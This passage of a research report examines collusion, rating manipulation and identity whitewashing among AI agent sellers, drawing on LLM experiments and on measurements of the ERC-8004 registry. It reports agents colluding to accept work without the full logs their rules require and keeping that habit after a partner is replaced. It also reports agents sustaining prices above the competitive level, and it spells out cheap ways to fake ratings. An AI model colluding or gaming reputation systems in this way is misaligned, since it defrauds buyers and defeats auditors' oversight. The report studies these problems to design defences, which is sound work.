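| | GPT-6-Luna | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewards stopped: remaining agent still accepts | 73% | 99% | 56% |
| Rewards stopped: newcomer accepts | 0% | 0% | 0% |
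| Rewards continue: runs in which collusion returns | 15 of 30 | 15 of 15 | 13 of 15 |
| Rewards continue, both agents new: runs in which collusion returns | 2 of 15 | 15 of 15 | 4 of 15 |

The remaining agents kept breaking the rule when paired with an agent that never did. While rewards continued, the newcomers learned to accept too. Collusion also returned in 69 of 90 runs in which the newcomer was a different model. Wiping both agents' memories when the rewards stopped ended collusion in every pair.

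The newcomer kept its predecessor's name, and in the main tests Cahyono told neither agent about the change, so the remaining agent might have believed it was still dealing with its old accomplice. Cahyono checked this with GPT-6-Luna by announcing that either Alice or Bob was a new agent with no memory of earlier episodes. The remaining agent accepted 73% of the time with or without the announcement, and never mentioned the replacement when giving its reasons. These runs had no rewards, and Cahyono didn't try the announcement with the other two models.

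The agents don't seem to have been loyal to their partners. In another test with GPT-6-Luna, an auditor asked each agent whether its partner had sent the full log, and the partner lost 10 points if the agent truthfully answered "no". Colluding agents told the truth all 60 times. Cahyono argues that they had learned to treat a summary as sufficient evidence, regardless of who the partner was.

Price collusion differs from Alice and Bob's collusion because a seller can profit by betraying the others. Dogwood had to recognise Cedar to punish it for cutting its price. Alice gained nothing comparable by turning on Bob, so the pair could keep colluding without the threat of retaliation. The experiment shows that a habit can continue after a partnership ends, but it provides little evidence on whether a cartel could survive if its members stopped recognising one another.

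Cahyono also tried two markets with GPT-6-Luna, but neither gave a usable test. In the first, two firms set prices repeatedly, and three of five pairs came to collude. After Cahyono replaced one firm, both firms' prices were in the range defined as collusive in only 9 of 30 periods, compared with all 30 when both firms stayed. New firms started by charging more than a monopolist would, so the drop came from higher prices rather than from a cartel breaking down.

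The second was an auction market with five buyers and five sellers. Cahyono wiped the sellers' memories and cleared their chat, but they read the public record of past trades and went on charging the last price. Prices in most sessions were already close to the competitive level, and no seller could gain by undercutting, so this isn't evidence of collusion. But it does suggest that if the translators' operators replaced all five agents after an antitrust case, the new agents could read in the log that everyone charges $10 and charge the same.

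### Fines and deposits against collusion

Cahyono also tried fining agents 10 points each time they accepted without the full log. When agents weren't told why their reward was lower, the fine had no significant effect in any of the three models. When an audit message named the violation, GPT-6-Luna colluded in 19% of episodes, down from 83% without a fine. The other two models still colluded in 82% and 86% of episodes.

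The fine was small, since it only cancelled the 10 points an agent earned by correctly accepting good work. A larger fine might have worked better. Cahyono cites an experiment by Liu and colleagues in which embodied agents (agents that control physical or simulated bodies) forfeited an "honesty deposit" if caught colluding. The deposit reduced collusion, but like the forfeitures Tomašev and colleagues propose, it works only if somebody can detect the collusion.

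### Mixed markets and hidden prices

In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026) studied pricing directly. Their agents, built mainly on the open model DeepSeek-R1, sold competing products and set a price in each period. The agents had access to their own sales and profits, but not to the formula that determined demand. "Patient" agents had instructions to pursue long-run profits, while "myopic" agents pursued immediate profits.

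| Sellers | Prices above the competitive level |
|---|---|
| Two myopic agents | about 0% |
| Two patient agents | 22% |
| One patient, one myopic | 10% |
| Two patient agents, one with less access to its rival's past prices | 7% |
| Two patient agents, one using a smaller model | 21% |
| One patient agent and a Q-learning program that has stopped learning | 2% |
| One patient agent and a Q-learning program that keeps learning | 8% |
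| Three patient agents | 36% |
| Four patient agents | 11% |
| Five patient agents | 3% |

The comparison most relevant to log design varied the agents' access to past prices. Prices stayed only 7% above the competitive level when one agent saw less of its rival's price history, compared with 22% when both had full access. Keppo and colleagues explain that an agent with poor information can't reliably notice a price cut, so it can't credibly threaten to punish one. This result agrees with Stigler's account but differs from the human experiments in which sellers competed harder when they saw one another's profits.

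It still doesn't show what anonymity would do, because with only two sellers, each knows that any price other than its own came from its rival. An experiment with at least three sellers could test the effect of anonymity by comparing fixed labels with shuffled ones, as suggested earlier for human markets.

Tewolde and colleagues describe the traveller's dilemma as a contest between two sellers setting prices, so "cooperation" in that game means keeping prices high at buyers' expense. The models partly managed this when they met the same rival every round, scoring 3.08 where full collusion would give 5. When rivals changed, they scored only 2.12, even though every rival had a number and a visible record. For these models, seeing a stranger's record supported less collusion than meeting the same rival again. The five translators meet every round, so they are closer to the case with a fixed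 rival.

Differences between sellers didn't always protect buyers. A larger and a smaller model took longer to settle on a price than two equal models did, but the larger one then led, the smaller one followed, and prices ended up almost as high.

The number of sellers made a bigger difference. Five agents, the same number as there are translators, failed to keep prices high during the experiment. Three agents reached high prices, but took longer than two agents did. If an entry fee drove two of the five translators out of the market, buyers might lose more from higher prices than they gained from less fraud. Sham competitors could have a similar effect.

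None of these four studies varied both the cost of a new identity and what sellers could see of their rivals. TruthMarketTwin might suit the experiment on fraud and collusion suggested earlier with human participants, because its sellers can already discard their names. For that experiment, they would also need to set their own prices and compete for a limited number of sales. Lei and colleagues already plan a version with limited demand.

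## Measurements of deployed agent registries

Deployed agents already share reputation logs, which researchers can read as easily as buyers can. The most studied logs follow ERC-8004, a registry standard that went live on Ethereum in January 2026 and reached BNB Smart Chain (BSC) and Base, two blockchains with lower fees, a few days later.

### How ERC-8004 works

An operator registers an agent in ERC-8004's Identity Registry by sending a transaction from a blockchain account. The registry gives the agent the next number in sequence and can store a link to a file describing the agent's services. Nobody checks who the operator is, unlike in China's state-run system, and one operator can register any number of agents. Gatta and colleagues therefore write that ERC-8004 provides a protocol identity but not an economic one.

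Ethereum's *ERC-8004* specification makes each identity a transferable token, so its owner can sell it. Ratings stay with the agent's number, so a buyer also gets the reputation. Owners in Tadelis's model sell their names privately, whereas anyone can see when an ERC-8004 token changes accounts. But they can't tell whether it was sold or moved between two accounts of the same operator. Many transfers are also routine. For example, an account associated with the platform Nookplot received 6,975 new identities on Base and transferred 6,909 of them, each to a different account.

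Anyone except an agent's owner or authorised managers can post feedback on the agent in the ERC-8004 registry. An entry contains a number, up to two labels such as "quality" or "uptime", and an optional link to further evidence. The reviewer's account is public. Reviewers can revoke their entries, but this only marks them as revoked. Anyone can reply to an entry. On Quicknode's *ERC-8004 Explorer*, an entry from the day after the launch gives agent 14645 a score of 80. Its comment praises the standardisation of agent interactions but doesn't mention any work the agent did.

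The first draft of *ERC-8004* (De Rossi, Crapis and Ellis, 2025) required an agent, when accepting a task, to authorise the client to leave feedback. This prevented strangers from posting bad ratings, but it did little against false praise, because a dishonest agent could have refused permission to its victims and granted it to sham customers. The deployed rules dropped this requirement, so a stranger can give an agent a terrible rating without buying its services.

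### What it costs Elm to start again

Suppose the translators use the Ethereum registry. Elm's operator registers, takes a buyer's $10 and sends back gibberish. The buyer posts a rating of 0, which costs about 5.5 cents, the median cost of an entry on Ethereum between January and May 2026, according to Xiong, Li and colleagues in *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*.

They published no figure for registration. Zhang, Luo and Kate measured it for a similar contract in *AgentValve*, and at the Ethereum prices they used, it cost between 2.5 and 12.5 cents. With that as a rough guide, Elm's operator has these options:

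| What the operator does | Cost | What buyers see |
|---|---|---|
| Posts nine ratings of 100 from other accounts | $0.50 | An average of 90 from ten ratings |
| Posts one rating of 180 from another account | $0.055 | An average of 90 from two ratings |
| Registers again as Fir | $0.025–$0.125 | No ratings |
| Registers again as Fir and posts one rating of 100 | $0.08–$0.18 | An average of 100 from one rating |

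The rating of 180 can offset the 0 because the contract accepts numbers up to 10³⁸ and its built-in summary takes a plain average. A cheat on this log may therefore not need a new name, since adding a high rating can cost less than starting again under one. Buyers who read the individual entries would still notice the 0, so using the new name, Fir, hides the bad rating from them better.

The translation market needs an entry fee of about $5.56 to deter whitewashing. A fee of 12.5 cents deters a seller only if cheating saves it no more than about 11 cents. Some agents sell services that cheap. *The Web4 Agent Economy* (Jin, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports 11.6 million payments on Base in 30 days, averaging 5.5 cents, through x402, a protocol for small automatic payments over the web. But feedback on Base costs a twentieth of what it costs on Ethereum. If registration is cheaper in the same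 proportion, a new name there costs less than a cent.

### Reviewers with a common source of money

Xiong and colleagues collected every registration and feedback entry on the three blockchains from launch to May 13, 2026. To find reviewers who might be working together, they checked who first sent each reviewer's account the currency it needed to pay fees. They then traced these payments back and grouped accounts whose funding came from the same source, even across blockchains.

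| | Ethereum | BSC | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registered agents | 32,343 | 90,145 | 50,985 |
| Feedback entries | 3,058 | 29,444 | 122,798 |
| Reviewers | 618 | 76 | 3,073 |
| Reviewers flagged as coordinated | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Feedback written by flagged reviewers | 41.4% | 96.3% | 92.6% |
| Rated agents with no feedback left after removing it | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |
| Median cost of one entry | $0.055 | $0.0042 | $0.0027 |

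A shared funding source doesn't prove that one operator controls the accounts. Strangers may have the same first funder if they withdraw from the same currency exchange or use a platform that pays new users' fees. Xiong and colleagues excluded funders that were smart contracts, but they don't mention excluding exchanges and give no false-positive rate. The percentages of flagged reviewers are therefore better read as the share who might be coordinated.

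The behavior of the largest groups is stronger evidence. On BSC, 20 accounts with the same funder wrote 21,863 entries, about three quarters of all the feedback there, and 73% of their entries gave a score of 70. Strangers using the same exchange would be unlikely to do that. The test also misses some groups, such as 80 accounts on Base that one operator funded through a smart contract. Each account gave ten agents a score of 100, and 79 of the accounts made no further transactions.

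Some coordinated reviewers on Ethereum seem to have been trying to deceive buyers, but coordinated reviewers don't always have that aim. On Ethereum, flagged reviewers had rated 81% of the agents that had feedback, a valid file and a service on offer. Where these agents also had other feedback, removing the flagged entries lowered their scores by a median of 15.9 points. On BSC, removing flagged feedback raised scores by a median of 9.1 points, which would be odd if the reviewers were trying to promote those agents. On Base, flagged reviewers had rated 98.5% of the rated agents that had no file, although buyers would struggle to find out what these agents did. Some of this feedback may come from automated scoring services that don't pretend to be independent reviewers.

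Payment records are also inconclusive. Only 0.6% of the entries on Base included a proof of payment, and flagged reviewers wrote 93% of those entries. Most of the proofs refer to real payments through an escrow account. The flagged reviewers may have bought from themselves, as Alder did from Birch, or copied someone else's payment reference. They may also be genuine customers whom the funding test wrongly flagged.

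### Counting agents that do nothing

Other counts also show that most registered agents are inactive, but their totals differ. Jin and colleagues found 386,665 identities and 527,270 feedback entries on 26 blockchains on August 3, 2026, and Zhang, Luo and Kate cite a count of more than 550,000 identities by October. For BSC, Jin and colleagues report only 11,705 feedback entries, well under half of what Xiong and colleagues found in May. Reviewers can't delete entries, so the teams must have counted differently. Jin and colleagues took totals from a public registry service, while Xiong and colleagues read the blockchains' own records.

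Xiong and colleagues found that only 3% of agents on Ethereum, 4% on BSC and 15% on Base had a valid file listing at least one service. OB-David, in *Does ERC-8004 Form an Agent-to-Agent Trust Network?*, studied Ethereum up to June 9 and found that about 95% of agents had never received client feedback. About 40% of agents belonged to owners with more than 250 agents each. *Agent-to-Agent Finance* (2026) cites work by Mafrur and Khusumanegara that also found many registrations but little activity.

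*A dataset of early blockchain-registered AI agents on Ethereum* (2026) reports that the first 10,000 agents on Ethereum received 980 feedback entries from only 197 accounts, and that nobody had revoked any. OB-David found that ordinary accounts wrote most of the feedback and that registered agents rarely rated one another. Programs can also use ordinary accounts, so this doesn't show that people wrote the feedback.

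On Ethereum, 446 transactions created 15,607 agents, nearly half the total. The reasons may be ordinary. Some platforms register identities in bulk and hand them out to users, and others use them to label services they already run. An operator might reserve names for later use. But *Toward Web 4.0* points out that no current standard guarantees that agents which look independent really are.

### Whitewashing remains unmeasured

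None of these studies measures whitewashing. That would require showing that an operator abandoned an identifier with a bad record and came back under another. Nobody appears to have published such a measurement.

The registries contain some of the data needed to detect whitewashing. A researcher could identify agents that stopped working after receiving bad ratings from reviewers outside the flagged groups, then look for later registrations with the same funder, payment account or web address. Operators abandon names for many other reasons, so the researcher would also need a comparison group of agents with good ratings. If badly rated agents had successors much more often, that would suggest whitewashing.

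Matching the agents' descriptions would be less useful. Xiong and colleagues found that 49,187 agents, nearly all on BSC, shared the same description of a trading agent. An operator who used fresh money and a new web address would also escape detection, so the result would be a minimum.

Whitewashing may also be rare at present because few buyers use the ratings. For tags scored from 0 to 100, Xiong and colleagues found that one extra rating of 100 was enough to raise the median agent's average to 90. An operator who can repair a reputation that easily has little need to abandon it. If the registries stopped fake ratings without making new names more expensive, whitewashing might become more common.

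### Tying feedback to payments

Xiong and colleagues recommend that each entry refer to a completed payment or task that the contract can verify. At present, at least 98.7% of entries on each blockchain refer to neither. Under a draft Ethereum standard for escrowed jobs, the buyer deposits the price, the seller submits the work, and an evaluator, who may be the buyer, accepts or rejects it. The reputation log could then use the result.

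This would stop Dogwood from rating Cedar without buying anything. Alder could still buy from Birch, because their operator would get the $10 back, minus transaction fees and any commission.

Rivals would also learn more if each rating had a verified link to a payment. Payments on Base are already public, but Xiong and colleagues often couldn't work out which agent had received one, because several agents may share an account and some platforms send every payment through the same escrow. Dogwood would have the same difficulty tracing Cedar's sales. With a verified link, everyone could see the buyer, seller, price and date. A zero-knowledge proof could perhaps show that a reviewer had paid at least a minimum amount without revealing how much, though the number of ratings would still give some indication of Cedar's sales.

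They also recommend making influence more expensive when more money depends on the rating. On Base, the median agent with traceable payments had received $0.70, 259 times the cost of the one entry that could change its score. Reviewers could put up a deposit and lose it if someone successfully disputed the rating, or the log could give more weight to reviewers who had paid the agent more. Deposits would have the same drawbacks as identity bonds. Weighting by payments would reveal the agent's sales, since readers can check the score only if they know how much each reviewer spent.

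Xiong and colleagues also suggest limiting the combined influence of reviewers who share a funder, and barring them from rating an agent whose owner belongs to the same group. Buyers would learn that Alder and Birch may be one business, and perhaps that Elm and Fir are too. But the cartel could use the same groups to connect Cedar with Gorse, a second name that Cedar's operator might use to undercut the others. Customers of the same exchange might also be limited to one reviewer's influence between them.

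Some repairs reveal little or nothing new. If the contract counted any rating above 100 as 100, the single rating of 180 would raise Elm's average to 50 instead of 90. Hiding inactive agents would also reveal little, and it would make searches easier. Fixing the unit for each label could reveal more. The Base registry contains 732 entries labelled "revenues", with values from 50 to 4,971. If these are true figures in dollars, a standard unit would make it easier for rivals to compare one another's sales.

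*Trustless Agents Plus (TAP)* proposes a non-transferable identity that links an agent's registrations on different blockchains. A bad rating on Base could then carry over to Ethereum, but rivals could also use the link to track the agent across blockchains. The identity depends on the agent's account, so an operator could still open another account and start again.

### Limiting what a cheat can take

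Zhang, Luo and Kate designed AgentValve to limit how much money fake identities can attract, without trying to identify them. Each agent extends a limited amount of trust to others. A payment goes through only if enough unused trust connects the buyer to the seller, directly or through other agents. These paths of trust resemble the chains of past service that Feldman, Lai and colleagues used to calculate reputations.

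In a small network adapted from their example, A and C are honest buyers, and each trusts B for up to $10. C also trusts A for $5. B is a cheat who also runs B1, B2, B3 and B4 and has set the trust limits among these identities at $1,000. C wants to pay B4 $15 for a translation, which requires sending $10 of trust through B and $5 through A and then B. The contract pays B4 and reserves these amounts until C gives feedback.

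| Link | Limit at the start | Reserved | Limit after a bad rating | Limit after a good rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C to B | $10 | $10 | $0 | $10 |
| C to A | $5 | $5 | $0 | $5 |
| A to B | $10 | $5 | $5 | $10 |
| B to B4 | $1,000 | $15 | $985 | $1,000 |
| C to B4 | none | – | none | $15 |
| Total from A and C to B's identities | $20 | $15 | $5 | $35 |

At the start, A and C can lose at most $20 between them, no matter how many identities B creates. If B4 sends gibberish and C complains, B's identities can take only $5 more. In the tests, adding 10,000 fake identities did not change the possible loss, but with a score based on everyone's ratings, the possible loss grew 10,000-fold.

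The limit applies to losses at any one time, so a patient cheat can still take more in total. B4 raises the limit to $35 by doing good work and can exploit the higher limit later, like the sellers in Gatta and colleagues' model. If C doesn't notice the gibberish before the deadline, the contract treats the missing feedback as neutral and restores the trust, so B4 can cheat again.

A new seller can get its first link from a designated honest member by paying a nonrefundable fee equal to the limit on that link. Elm's operator would have to pay $10 for the chance to steal $10, and pay again to return as Fir. An honest translator, who makes $5 a job, would recover the fee after two jobs. But an entrant trying to undercut the cartel and take all five jobs at once would need links worth nearly $50, about twice the profit from those jobs. Taking the jobs one at a time would require a smaller fee,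 but would give the cartel longer to respond.

Honest buyers may also find their payments blocked. Zhang and colleagues built a test network from past transfers between owners of registered agents on Ethereum. Of 100 sample payments, 44 were larger than the network could support by any route. Only half succeeded, even with generous limits on the length and number of routes. In a simulated network with many more links, all succeeded. A payment over a single link costs 4 to 21 cents on Ethereum, so a market would need a cheaper blockchain for the tiny payments that Jin and colleagues counted.

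AgentValve reveals more about rivals than any of the other repairs. Anyone can reconstruct the network from the blockchain, including who trusts whom, the limits, and the amount and route of each payment. Dogwood could see Cedar's customers and prices. It could also see Cedar's unfinished jobs, because the contract publishes reserved amounts. Zhang and colleagues cite earlier trust networks that kept payments private, but they don't include this protection in their design.

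Dogwood could also punish Cedar by posing as a buyer and leaving a bad rating, which could destroy some of the trust that connects Cedar to its customers. Zhang and colleagues prove that if routes have at most six links, an attacker who has paid honest agents $10 in total can destroy at most $50 of trust between honest agents. A cheaper tactic is to block others from using a route by reserving it, leaving no feedback until the deadline, and then reserving it again. The designers leave a full defence against this to future work.

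### No evidence of price-fixing so far

None of the registry studies tested for price-fixing among registered agents, and none reports any. The coordinated reviewers that Xiong and colleagues describe are accounts that may be manipulating ratings, not sellers who agree on prices. The feedback log doesn't require entries to include prices. Most registered agents offer no service, so few could compete for the same customers.

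x402 sellers answer a request for a service with a price, so a researcher could look for collusion by making repeated requests and recording the quotes. Identical prices alone wouldn't prove collusion. Stronger evidence would be a seller cutting its price and then losing customers to a rival's selective discount, much as Bajari and Yeo looked for bids that retaliated against one company. The researcher would need to know which agent received each payment, which Xiong and colleagues often couldn't establish.

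Sellers can collect the same quotes. If the registry also listed Cedar's revenue, Dogwood could divide it by Cedar's quoted price to estimate how many jobs Cedar had sold.
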